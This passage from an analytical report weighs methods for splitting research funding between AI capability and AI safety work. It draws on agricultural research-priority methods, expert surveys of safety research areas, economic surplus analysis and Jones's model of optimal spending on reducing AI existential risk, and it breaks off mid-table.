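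Averaging the criteria also affects the result. Research has to be answerable, effective and deliverable to do any good, so there is a case for multiplying these scores and the burden reduction score instead. That gives 0.24 for capability and 0.15 for safety, a much clearer lead for capability. Multiplying treats the scores as probabilities and fractions of the burden, which they are not, but averaging them is no better justified.

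A yes-or-no scale also can't record that an expert expects research to do harm. An expert who thinks capability research will make a catastrophe more likely can only answer no on burden reduction, the same answer as one who thinks it will make no difference. If the panel could give negative marks, and capability research got −40 instead of 40 on this criterion, its mean score would fall from 67 to 51. Health researchers could mostly ignore the possibility that research does harm, but it is central to the argument about AI.

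Scores of 67 and 65, or 62.5 and 69.2, don't justify dividing the budget about evenly, because the panel judged each kind of research without specifying how much of it there would be. Safety researchers might be able to put ten times their present compute to good use, or they might run out of good experiments after doubling it. Experts could give the same answers on all five criteria in either case, although safety should get a much larger budget in the first. The right split depends on what the last unit of spending on each side yields, which the panel didn't consider.

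Dividing the money in proportion to the scores would also largely rule out very unequal splits. Rudan reports that scores typically range from just above 90 to below 20. If one option scored 90 and the other 20, the lower-scoring one would still get 18 percent of the money. The calculation could hardly ever produce the starting split of 6 to 94, even if that split were correct.

According to Alston and colleagues, a panel can compare budgets of different sizes only if each budget is one of the options. In agriculture, the panel might compare the present budget with one that gives crop programmes 10 percent more and cuts everything else. For AI, experts could score the starting split against splits of 12 to 88 and 25 to 75. This would at least make them think about what safety researchers would do with the extra compute and what capability researchers would have to drop.

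### Ranking research within AI safety

Experts have scored real options within safety research. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) listed 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security, from interpretability to protecting models from theft. Of the 515 researchers invited to rate the areas they knew, 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025.

Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area on a five-point scale. The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. The tractability statement was that an additional $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to give each area a score out of 25.

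| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
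| Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

This design improves on the standard CHNRI procedure in two ways. Because it multiplies importance by tractability, an area can't make up for being intractable just by being important. And because the tractability statement is about an additional sum of money, ratings of it come closer to measuring marginal returns.

The main weakness is that each area got only about five assessments on average. The 53 experts would have been enough for a stable CHNRI ranking if they had all scored every area. Three people rated the importance of the top area, and it would have come third if one of them had chosen "agree" instead of "strongly agree". O'Brien and colleagues left 29 areas out of the ranking because too few people had rated them, and they advise treating the results as one piece of evidence among many.

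The ranking also depends on the size of the grant. Respondents rated access control (who can use a model and how) 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that areas like this need larger programmes lasting several years. A government with a billion dollars may therefore rank such an area much higher than a foundation with 10 million would.

All the options were kinds of safety research, so the survey can help a funder divide a safety budget but not decide how large it should be. The experts thought the money would be useful, since 52 of the 53 rated at least one area as both important and tractable, but nobody asked them what the same 10 million dollars would achieve in capability research.

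### How many researchers want more safety research

Larger surveys have covered safety research as a whole. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports how much AI researchers thought it should be prioritised, on a scale from "much less" to "much more". The share who wanted more priority for safety rose from 49 percent in 2016 to 68 percent in 2022 and 70 percent in 2023, when 1,329 people answered the question. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) also reports 68 percent, from a separate survey of machine-learning researchers.

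The answers are impressively consistent, but they don't imply any particular share. Someone who thinks safety should get 7 percent of research instead of 6 would answer "more", and so would someone who wants half. The question also leaves out what should get less priority in exchange.

Safety's share of conference papers has also risen more than fivefold since 2023. A researcher who wanted more safety research then might now be satisfied, or might be more worried because AI systems are so much more capable.

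What researchers count as safety also matters. In the 2024 preprint of the same paper, one version of the question defines safety research as research aimed mainly at minimising AI's risks rather than improving its capabilities. That could include work on misinformation or privacy as well as on catastrophes.

The difference shows up in the survey mentioned earlier, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), in which only 3 percent of AI researchers named an existential threat as their main worry. Another 4 percent named alignment and control, 11 percent malicious use and 9 percent misinformation. This is compatible with 70 percent wanting more safety research, since people can support work on a danger that isn't their greatest worry. But it suggests that many of them would spend the extra money differently from a funder concerned with extinction.

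O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In it, 77 percent prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over directly pursuing artificial general intelligence, and 23 percent chose the reverse. A member who only slightly preferred the first aim counts the same as one who would stop all capability research, so the result does not support giving safety 77 percent of research effort.

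### Who sits on the panel

Safety researchers see the risks very differently from their colleagues. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports how strongly experts agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and engineers 3.57. A panel with one safety researcher in ten would therefore lean slightly towards agreeing, while a panel made up half of safety researchers would lean towards disagreeing.

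A difference like this could easily decide the invented example, in which capability scores 67 and safety 65. Suppose safety researchers would give safety 70 and capability 62, while capability researchers would give safety 60 and capability 72. A panel with 25 researchers from each side produces the scores in the example. With 35 safety researchers and 15 capability researchers, the two scores swap. If the organisers recruited authors in proportion to conference papers, only about 8 percent of the panel would work on safety, and capability would win by 71 to 61. The present size of each field would then influence its next budget, much as it does under precedence.

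Both sides also have something to gain. A capability researcher at a frontier lab may own shares in the company, and a safety researcher may depend on the grants the panel is discussing. Rudan argues that no single expert can have undue influence on a CHNRI ranking, because each contributes only a small part of the total. An interest that most of the panel shares could still bias the ranking.

O'Brien and colleagues mainly recruited people who had written important papers in each area, and encouraged them to rate the areas they knew. This was reasonable, because experts do badly outside their own speciality, but it meant that many were probably judging whether their own field deserved 10 million dollars. The answers were anonymous, so nobody could check whether people favoured their own work.

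Sponsors and organisers can influence a survey too. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the organisation behind the 2023 survey focuses on existential risk, and that asking for the probability of extinction imposes one view of what matters. Open Philanthropy, which funds a good deal of safety research, helped pay for the survey. But Grace and colleagues paid participants and revealed little about the content beforehand, so that worried people wouldn't be especially likely to respond. Only about 10 percent of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI. Both surveys had low response rates, 15 percent for the 2023 survey and under 8 percent for O'Donovan's.

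Experts don't always want more resources for their field's core work. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the views of 59 attendees of a 2026 summit on existential risk. They were asked to pick up to three of 14 sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15 percent chose technical safety research, which came tenth, while advocacy and policy were at the top. Attendees broadly agreed that the field was short of talented people rather than money, a shortage that would limit what a larger budget could achieve in the short run.

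Critics on the forum where the organisers published the results complained that the invitations had favoured people with similar views, some of whom had read memos arguing for the priorities that then scored well. An organiser replied that many had probably formed their opinions before reading the memos. One critic pointed out that the question about directing "more or less" resources to each risk was ambiguous. Some people may have voted for more of everything, while others may have assumed a fixed total and voted for less on some risks to leave more for the ones they favoured. The average of these two kinds of answer is hard to interpret.

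Panels often include none of the people who bear the risks. Researchers took part in all the exercises that McGregor and colleagues reviewed, but patients or community members took part in only 29 percent. In AI, the public might well choose differently from researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 9 percent of AI researchers thought AI's risks outweigh its benefits, compared with 28 percent of the British public in a separate survey.

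Asking different people different questions is better than excluding everyone with an interest, which would leave a panel that knows too little. Alston and colleagues want scientists to estimate technical matters, such as the chance of success, and those responsible for research policy to decide how much each objective matters. An AI funder could ask safety researchers whether a technique is likely to work, ask engineers whether labs would adopt it, and let people who answer to the public decide how much weight to give to preventing a catastrophe. It could also publish each group's scores separately, so that readers can see whether the result depends on who was on the panel.

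Experts can also help set the size of the budget if the funder asks about specific changes. Alston and colleagues suggest asking scientists what they would expect to achieve with current funding and with, say, 10 percent more or less. At the starting split, 10 percent more for safety is 0.6 units of compute out of 100, less than 1 percent of what other research uses. A lab could ask its safety teams what they would do with those 0.6 units and its capability teams what they would lose without them. Both would have a reason to exaggerate, so the lab could check by making the change for three months and comparing the results with each team's predictions.

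## Estimating the economic gains from research

If scientists expect that 10 percent more funding would let them breed wheat that costs 5 percent less to grow, an economist can estimate the dollar value of that improvement, which expert scoring can't do. The usual method, economic surplus analysis, adds up the gains to a product's buyers and producers. The economist Zvi Griliches published the first formal estimate for farm research in 1958. He estimated that each dollar spent on hybrid corn research returned about 7 dollars a year, forever (Rao, Hurley and Pardey, 2019, *Recalibrating the Reported Returns to Agricultural R&D*).

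### How a lower cost becomes a gain

A buyer who would have paid 10 dollars for something and gets it for 7 has a surplus of 3 dollars. A seller who receives 7 dollars for something that cost 5 to make has a surplus of 2. When research lowers the cost of production, producers supply more at any given price (economists say the supply curve shifts), and the extra supply pushes the price down. Buyers pay less for what they were already buying, and they buy more. Producers get a lower price but also have lower costs.

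For a closed market, meaning one with no outside trade, Alston and colleagues give the total yearly gain as

$$\text{gain} = PQK\,(1 + 0.5\,Z\eta), \qquad Z = \frac{K\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + \eta}$$

- $P$ is the price before the research and $Q$ the quantity sold each year, so $PQ$ is what customers spend.
- $K$ is the fall in the cost of a unit, as a fraction of the original price.
- $\varepsilon$, the elasticity of supply, is the percentage by which producers raise output when the price rises by 1 percent.
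- $\eta$, the elasticity of demand, is the percentage by which customers buy more when the price falls by 1 percent.
- $Z$ is the fall in price that results, as a fraction of the original price.

$PQK$ is the saving on what people already bought. The rest of the formula adds the gain from new sales, since total sales grow by a fraction $Z\eta$. The gain on each new sale ranges from almost the full saving to almost nothing, so the average is half the saving.

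Suppose customers spend 200 billion dollars a year on AI services, research cuts the cost of providing them by 20 percent, and the elasticities of supply and demand are both 1. The price falls by 10 percent, sales rise by 10 percent, and the gain is 200 × 0.2 × 1.05, or 42 billion dollars a year. The demand elasticity is reasonable, since Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimate a short-run figure just above 1 for language models, but the supply elasticity is a guess.

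A bad guess at the elasticities would hardly change the total gain. It would be 41.3 billion with a demand elasticity of 0.5 and 42.7 billion with an elasticity of 2. The elasticities mainly affect how the gain is split between customers and producers. Each group gets half in the example, but customers would get two-thirds with a demand elasticity of 0.5 and one-third with an elasticity of 2.

The result depends far more on another of the formula's assumptions, that research lowers the cost of every unit by the same amount. If research mainly helps the highest-cost producers and leaves the lowest-cost producers' costs unchanged, the gain is only 22 billion. Alston and colleagues admit that economists seldom have the evidence to tell which assumption is closer to the truth.

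### Success, adoption and delay

Before the research is done, analysts have to forecast $K$. As in the fuller congruence index, they multiply the cost saving from a successful result by the chance of success and the adoption rate. They repeat this for every year, since adoption takes time and the result eventually becomes obsolete. Then they discount each year's gain, because money received sooner can earn interest. Alston and colleagues suggest a discount rate of 3 to 5 percent after inflation for most cases.

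The table applies this to an invented research programme that costs 10 billion dollars a year for three years, starting now. It has a 50 percent chance of finding a way to cut the cost of AI services by 20 percent. Labs start using the method in year 3 and have replaced it with something better by year 8. Gains are in billions of dollars, and the discount rate is 5 percent.

| Year | Adoption | Expected cost saving | Gain | Value today |
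|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 2% | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 40% | 4% | 8.1 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 80% | 8% | 16.3 | 12.8 |
| 6 | 80% | 8% | 16.3 | 12.2 |
| 7 | 40% | 4% | 8.1 | 5.7 |

The gains have a present value of 40.8 billion and the research costs 28.6 billion, so the programme has a net gain of 12.2 billion. Delaying the benefits by two years would cut the net gain to 8.4 billion. If the chance of success were 30 percent instead of 50, the programme would lose about 4 billion.

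Agricultural research takes longer to produce benefits. Rao and colleagues find that benefits began on average about 6 years after the research started, and that evaluators counted them until about year 31.

Most of these numbers have to come from the scientists, who may be too optimistic about their chances of success, the size of the saving and the speed of adoption. Trial results can also mislead, because a plant breeder compares two varieties with the same fertiliser, but a farmer who switches varieties will often change the fertiliser as well. Alston and colleagues want that cost included. Similarly, an AI lab that halves the computing needed for each answer, but needs more memory chips to do it, has cut the cost by less than half. If the cheaper service draws chips away from other uses, the loss there offsets part of the gain.

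The analyst also needs to estimate what would have happened without the research. If a competitor would have found the same method a year later, the programme gives society the method only one year sooner, though the lab may have made a good deal of money.

### Why safety research doesn't fit

This method suits capability research well because AI services have prices, companies know what it costs to serve a customer, and a lab can measure how much computing a new technique saves. But safety research mainly prevents harm, which has no market price, so the formula fails for the same reason congruence does.

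Worse, the formula can give safety research a negative value. Suppose researchers develop a way to monitor models that prevents serious accidents but raises the cost of AI services by 2 percent. Then $K$ is −0.02, and the formula gives a loss of about 4 billion dollars a year.

Agricultural economists face a milder version of this problem. In *Returns to Food and Agricultural R&D Investments Worldwide, 1958-2011*, Hurley, Pardey and Rao (2014) report lower returns for research on natural resources than for most other kinds, and suggest this may be because many of its benefits never pass through a market. They also report a lower median return for basic research than for applied research, 30 percent a year against 44 percent, and think the likelier explanation is that the benefits of basic research are hard to trace. Actual returns to both natural resource and basic research may therefore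 be higher than reported.

### Subtracting the harm to outsiders

One possible fix is to borrow from how Alston and colleagues treat environmental damage. Farm chemicals can pollute groundwater or kill the insects that keep a neighbour's pests in check, and the farmer doesn't pay for this, so they add these costs to the analysis. If research makes a crop cheaper and farmers grow more of it, the analyst estimates the extra damage and subtracts it from the gain. Research may also reduce the damage without making the crop cheaper, which benefits society but not farmers, and much safety research fits this pattern.

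Suppose AI services cause an expected 60 billion dollars of harm a year to people who neither buy nor sell them, as would a 0.1 percent yearly chance of a disaster costing 60 trillion dollars. In the earlier example, capability research raised sales by 10 percent and produced a gain of 42 billion dollars. If harm rises in proportion to sales, it grows by 6 billion dollars, which reduces the net gain to 36 billion. But capability research may also make each use of AI more dangerous. If the harm per unit of service rose by about 55 percent, the whole gain would disappear.

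By the same figures, a year of safety research that lowers expected harm by 10 percent is worth 6.6 billion dollars a year in the enlarged market. A funder can calculate a recommended split by assuming that these gains come from the starting split of 6 to 94, and that each kind of research produces gains in proportion to the square root of its compute, as in the earlier formula for diminishing returns. These calculations treat harm per unit of service as constant.

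| Expected harm at the start | Net gain from capability research | Gain from safety research | Best safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 41.4 | 0.7 | 0.4% |
| 23 | 39.7 | 2.5 | 6% |
| 60 | 36 | 6.6 | 34% |
| 200 | 22 | 22 | 94% |

The starting split is right if the expected harm from AI is about $23 billion a year. The recommended share for safety is highly sensitive to that figure and to how well safety research works. With $60 billion of expected harm a year, a safety programme that lowered it by 10 percent should get 34 percent of the compute, but one that lowered it by 5 percent should get only 12 percent.

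This correction makes the comparison possible, but the result now depends almost entirely on the estimate of harm, which requires a probability of disaster and a money value for the lives lost. Alston and colleagues say that analysts can do little except qualify their results heavily when they lack good information about outside harm. That information is missing for AI.

They also doubt that changing the mix of research is the best way to deal with environmental damage, since other policies may do it more cheaply. Similarly, a government could restrict dangerous uses of AI or make companies pay for the harm they cause, which would leave less harm for safety research to prevent. But a regulator can only require safeguards that already exist, and a company can't pay damages for a catastrophe that destroys it.

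The discount rate matters more for safety research than for capability research, because some of the harm may be far off. A dollar of harm prevented 30 years from now counts as 23 cents today at a rate of 5 percent and 41 cents at 3 percent. Some economists would use a lower rate out of concern for future generations. Alston and colleagues prefer to keep the rate unchanged and count the future damage explicitly.

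### Safety research as maintenance

Farm research also prevents losses directly. A wheat variety that resists a fungus may lose its resistance after some years because the fungus evolves, and breeders then need to develop a new variety just to maintain yields. Economists call this work maintenance research. The gain is the difference between the present yield and the lower yield that farmers would otherwise get.

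Sparger, Norton and colleagues (2013), in *Is the share of agricultural maintenance research rising in the United States?*, estimate from surveys of scientists that maintenance makes up about 40 percent of US agricultural research, up from about a third 25 years earlier. According to an earlier Virginia Tech thesis, *Is the Share of Agricultural Maintenance Research Rising?* (2009), maintenance rose from 35 percent of research on particular commodities in 1986 to 41 percent in 2008, and made up 29 percent of other agricultural research.

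Economists have used the value of prevented losses to calculate how much protective research is worth paying for. Chai, Senay and colleagues did this for five fungal diseases of wheat in *Multi-peril pathogen risks to global wheat production* (2022). They mapped where the climate allows each fungus to live and used American records to estimate how often it causes small or large losses. In simulations based on these estimates, losses averaged 4.2 billion dollars a year if farmers manage the diseases well and 10.8 billion if they don't. They then calculated the most the world could spend on research and still have a 95 percent chance of earning a return of at least 10 percent a year, which was between 350 and 974 million dollars a year.

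The world was spending about 185 million a year on public research into all wheat pests and diseases and 540 million on other wheat research, so protective research received 26 percent of the total. If spending on other research stayed the same, the recommended sums would raise that share to between 39 and 64 percent.

These recommendations are probably too high. The calculation assumes that research can prevent the entire loss, although Chai and colleagues say that a cost-effective programme is unlikely to restore yields fully. If research could prevent only half the losses, the justified spending would also halve, and the lower figure of 175 million would be slightly less than the world already spends. Burden matching has the same weakness.

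The comparison with maintenance works best for protection against people who misuse AI. Attackers look for new ways around a model's safeguards, much as a fungus evolves around a plant's resistance, so the work never ends. Philip Pardey, an agricultural economist, has argued that each success in breeding resistant wheat "sows the seeds of its own destruction". He wants $108 million a year, permanently, for research on three wheat rusts, according to *Tackling wheat rust diseases requires $108 million a year, study shows* from the International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center (CIMMYT). Most rust projects have funding for a fixed period. If a lab treated safeguards as a project to finish, they would also be failing a few years later.

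The comparison with maintenance research works less well for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Maintenance keeps something that already works from failing, but nobody has a proven method of controlling such systems, so this research is closer to breeding the first resistant crop variety.

Capability research also makes existing safety methods obsolete, whereas rust evolves whether or not breeders raise yields. An AI funder can therefore reduce the need for maintenance by slowing capability research, but a wheat funder has no equivalent option.

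Wheat researchers also have records of what happens without their work, and AI safety has nothing comparable. Stem rust epidemics were frequent in the United States before 1960 and rare after resistant varieties spread. In 1935, a bad year, American farmers lost a fifth of their wheat to rust. Economists used such records to estimate that stem rust research saved wheat worth $1.12 billion a year between 1961 and 2009, according to CIMMYT's *Global research to control stem rust disease saves wheat farmers losses* (2013).

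For these reasons, 40 percent is not a target for AI. It is the share American scientists said they were spending on maintenance, not the share they should have spent. Part of AI's maintenance is also capability work, such as keeping a model's knowledge up to date. Still, the figure shows that a mature research system can spend over a third of its effort on avoiding losses without anyone thinking this slows progress. Maintenance may also be easy to neglect. Sparger and colleagues suggest that as American researchers rely more on money from outside their state, less of their work may go to maintenance.

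### The record in agriculture

Hundreds of studies have used these methods to evaluate past farm research, and most report very high returns. Hurley and colleagues collected 2,049 estimates of the internal rate of return. The average was 67.6 percent a year, the median was 42.6 percent, and the highest was 5,645 percent.

Such rates of return can't be taken literally as yearly growth. US government agencies and state experiment stations spent $4.1 billion on farm research in 2000. Hurley and colleagues calculate that if that money grew by 67.6 percent a year, it would be worth over 6 million times the world's yearly output by 2050.

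Reading an internal rate of return as a growth rate is misleading. Suppose a project costs 100 dollars and pays back 200 a year later. Its internal rate of return is 100 percent. At that rate, 100 dollars would grow to more than 100 billion after 30 years, but only if the owner kept finding projects just as good. If the owner instead puts the 200 dollars in a bank at 3 percent, the total after 30 years is about 470 dollars, equivalent to growth of 5.3 percent a year. Economists call this more realistic rate the modified internal rate of return.

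Hurley, Rao and Pardey (2014), in *Re-examining the Reported Rates of Return to Food and Agricultural Research*, recalculated earlier estimates in this way, and the median fell from 39 to 9.8 percent a year. With a larger collection of studies, Rao and colleagues later got a median of 16.4 percent. But they assumed an interest rate of 10 percent, so a project that only broke even would have shown a return of 10 percent. Their benefit-cost ratio is easier to interpret. At that interest rate, the median project returned $5.40 in benefits for each dollar of cost. Farm research still looks like a very good investment, though not as good as the earlier estimates suggested.

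The choice of measure also affects which projects look best. Rao and colleagues ranked 412 evaluations by internal rate of return and again by the ratio of benefits to costs, and some moved by more than 300 places. This matters for AI because quick returns raise the internal rate of return. A capability project that costs 100 million dollars and earns 200 million a year later would have a rate of 100 percent. A safety project that costs the same and prevents a billion dollars of damage after 15 years would have a rate of 17 percent. At a discount rate of 5 percent, however, the safety project's benefits would be worth 481 million dollars today and the capability project's only 190 million.

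High reported returns haven't kept research budgets from falling. Public spending on farm research in the United States fell by a third over two decades, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Investment in U.S. Public Agricultural Research and Development Has Fallen*. Hurley and colleagues think policymakers may not have believed the reported returns. That is plausible, but budgets fall for many reasons, and they might have fallen further without the studies.

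Economists have less evidence about whether forecasts of future gains change how funders divide budgets. The IAASTD global report, an international assessment of agricultural science, found that industrialised countries increasingly used formal models to allocate research funds. For several studies of priorities in Africa, it concluded that the extent to which anyone used the results "remains unclear". It considered these methods very useful for choosing among applied programmes but of very little use for dividing money between basic and applied research. Choosing between capability and safety research raises the same difficulty, because it also compares research that has a market with research that mostly doesn't.

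### When the change is too large

Economic surplus analysis is meant for small changes, such as a crop becoming a few percent cheaper. But the price of machine intelligence has already fallen roughly a thousandfold, according to a later version of Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis's paper on the market for language models.

For small price changes, the shape of the demand curve hardly affects the estimated gain. The usual formula assumes a straight line. An equally reasonable choice is a curve with a constant elasticity of 1, which means that customers always spend the same total. The table shows the yearly gain under each assumption in a $200 billion market, if the price falls by as much as the cost.

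| Fall in cost | Gain with a straight line (billions) | Gain with constant elasticity (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44 | 45 |
| 50% | 125 | 139 |
| 90% | 261 | 461 |
| 99.9% | 300 | 1,382 |

If the price of AI falls by 20 percent, a straight demand line and a curved one give almost identical estimates of the economic gain, but if it falls a thousandfold, the estimate from the curved line is more than four times as large. The straight line is a poor guide to large price falls because it implies that customers would only double their use of AI if it were free. To estimate the gain from such a fall, an economist would need to know how people would use AI at prices far below any they have yet paid, and data from today's market can't show that.

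The method also assumes that the rest of the economy stays much the same, which is reasonable for cassava. But if AI could do most office work, it would change wages, the price of electricity and how much people can spend on everything else. Alston and colleagues note that when displaced workers can't quickly find new jobs, that cost should be subtracted from the gains. In agriculture this cost is usually small compared with the gains, but for AI it might be as large. Estimating such effects across the whole economy takes a different kind of model.

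Adding up gains and losses also relies on a moral assumption. Economists count a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they do. Such compensation is possible in principle for farmers who lose income because wheat gets cheaper, but not for people who die in a catastrophe.

Economists usually advise governments to judge research by its average result and ignore the risk, because a government funds so many projects that the failures and successes balance out. Alston and colleagues make an exception for research on a product that the whole country's income depends on, and AI may become such a product. A 99.9 percent chance of gaining $102 billion, combined with a 0.1 percent chance of losing $60 trillion, has the same average as a certain gain of $42 billion, but few governments would consider the two equally good.

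## Cost-benefit analysis of preventing an AI catastrophe

Economic surplus analysis could compare safety research with capability research only after someone had estimated the expected harm from AI in dollars. Most of that harm consists of deaths, and governments have a standard way to put a dollar value on reducing the risk of death. A funder can use it to assess whether reducing the chance of a catastrophe by a given amount is worth the cost.

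### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying from some hazard this year, and each would pay $1,000 to eliminate that risk. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. It measures what people will pay for small cuts in risk, not the price of any particular person's life.

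Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes two ways to estimate the value of a statistical life. Researchers can ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or infer it from how much people spend on smoke alarms and how much extra pay they want for a dangerous job. US agencies mostly use wage data. For 2021, the Department of Transportation used a value of $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

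At $10 million a life, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year of US GDP per head (about $85,000). This extrapolates far beyond the underlying studies, where the risks are often around 1 in 10,000. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a risk of that size may not be able to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk.

### Jones's model

The best-known attempt to apply the figure to AI is by an economist at Stanford, Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* In the model, one person stands for the whole population and divides an income $y$ between consumption $c$ and spending $x$ on reducing the risk of extinction. The risk, $\delta(x)$, comes once, at the end of a period of about ten years, and it falls as spending rises. If the person survives, the rest of their life is worth $V$. AI arrives whatever they do.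 They choose $x$ to maximise

$$u(c) + (1-\delta(x))\,\beta V, \qquad c + x = y$$

where $u(c)$ is the satisfaction they get from consumption and $\beta$ discounts the future.

The best choice follows the rule for the last dollar. Another dollar of consumption should add as much satisfaction as another dollar of safety adds by making survival more likely, so $u'(c) = -\delta'(x)\,\beta V$. Rearranging this gives

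$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \times \delta \times v$$

- $s$ is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, so the left side is that spending relative to consumption.
- $\eta$ is the elasticity of risk to spending, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent.
- $\delta$ is the risk.
- $v$ is the value of remaining life, as a multiple of consumption.

Jones starts with a rough calculation that uses deliberately low numbers. A life worth $10 million is worth about 180 times the $56,000 that an average American consumes in a year. With a risk of 1 percent and an elasticity of 0.01, the result is 0.01 × 1 percent × 180, or 1.8 percent. This elasticity is very low, since doubling the spending would cut a 1 percent risk only to 0.993 percent. Jones had no measurement of the elasticity and chose 0.01 because it seemed plausible.

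The fuller version needs a curve for how risk responds to spending:

$$\delta(x) = \delta_0\left(1 - \varphi + \varphi e^{-ax}\right)$$

Here $\delta_0$ is the risk if nobody spends anything, $\varphi$ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, and $a$ is how effective the spending is. In the baseline, the risk is 1 percent over ten years, and spending could remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable risk, lowering the total from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. Jones doesn't count future generations in the baseline.

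| Case | Best spending (share of GDP, every year) | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Half the risk (0.5%) | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Twice the risk (2%) | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |

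Jones then ran 10 million simulations that drew the uncertain numbers at random, including the risk (from 0 to 2 percent) and the share of it that spending could remove (from none to all). Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. Raising the maximum risk to 10 percent raised the average to 20.7 percent.

The published chapter, in the 2025 book *The Economics of Transformative AI*, keeps Jones's main conclusion of at least 1 percent of GDP a year in most of the cases considered. Gilson (2026) repeats the average of just over 8 percent in an article for Stanford's business school.

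### Why a third of the simulations give zero

In 33.1 percent of the simulations, the best amount to spend was nothing, because even the first dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of safety. By Jones's approximation, the first dollar is worth spending if the product of three numbers is greater than 1: the effectiveness of a year's GDP, the number of years, and the value of the removable risk in years of GDP. At the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. Cutting either the effectiveness or the removable share of the risk to a fifth of its baseline value lowers the product to 0.6, and cutting the risk from 1 percent to 0.1 percent lowers it to 0.3. Any one of these changes reduces the recommended spending to zero.

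Whether optimal spending is zero also depends on the shape of the returns curve. In Jones's curve, the first dollar has a limited effect, so it may not be worth spending. With the square-root curve from earlier sections, the first dollar is always worth spending because returns are extremely high when spending is near zero.

Recommended spending was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65.1 percent of the simulations and a smaller positive amount in fewer than 2 percent. Saying that most simulations justify spending 1 percent is therefore nearly the same as saying that most justify any spending at all. Someone who doesn't know which simulation is right should choose the one budget that does well on average across all of them, not the 8.1 percent average, which comes from a different calculation.

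### Ten years of spending for the price of one

The baseline result fails a simple check. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP costs about $13,400 a person each year, or $134,000 over the ten years. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth $33,000 a person at $10 million a life. Even removing the whole 1 percent risk would be worth only $100,000 a person, which is less than the spending.

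The cause appears to be mismatched units. Jones measures spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of life in single years of consumption, so the calculation treats ten years of spending as one. After allowing for ageing and discounting, Jones's baseline values the remaining life at about 122 years of consumption, or 12.2 ten-year periods. Using 122 in the formula reproduces the 15.8 percent exactly.

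Correcting the units has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. At the baseline, the first dollar then buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk passes about 2.4 percent. Jones's figure of 8.3 percent of GDP is the best amount if the risk is 5 percent, which was the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers (though that question gave no time period). If the risk is 10 percent, the best amount is 15.8 percent. By a rough calculation, the best amount would be zero in about four-fifths of the simulations, instead of a third.

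The rough case needs the same correction. In dollars, it is 0.01 × 1 percent × $10 million, or a total of $1,000 per person. For 340 million Americans over ten years, that is $34 billion a year, or about 0.1 percent of GDP.

Gordon and Loeb's 2002 result from information security gives another check. They showed that, under broad assumptions, spending on protection should never exceed about 37 percent of the expected loss, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The limit applies to the shape of Jones's curve. A 1 percent risk is an expected loss of $100,000 per person. If money can remove only half of it, the limit is about $18,000 per person, or 2.2 percent of GDP a year for ten years. Jones's 15.8 percent is far above that limit, but spending 1 percent of GDP would be below it.

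The headline figure of 1 percent could still be right. US GDP is about $31 trillion, so spending 1 percent of it every year for ten years would cost $3.1 trillion. If a life is valued at $10 million, the benefits would cover the cost if the spending lowered every American's risk of death by 0.09 percentage points, for example from 1 percent to 0.91 percent.

### How well the spending works

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued that safety research achieves much more with current models than it could a few years earlier. Gan finds this argument encouraging, but it doesn't give regulators a figure they can use.

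The existing estimates are guesses. Shulman and Thornley list measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would together cost the US less than $400 billion over ten years. They judge that these measures would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points, and think 0.5 points is more likely. The table compares their guesses with Jones's by showing what $100 billion, spent over ten years, would buy. It values each life at $10 million, without discounting, and assumes that a quarter of the spending on Shulman and Thornley's measures would bring a quarter of the benefit.

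| Assumption | Fall in each American's risk of death (percentage points) | Value to Americans |
|---|---|---|
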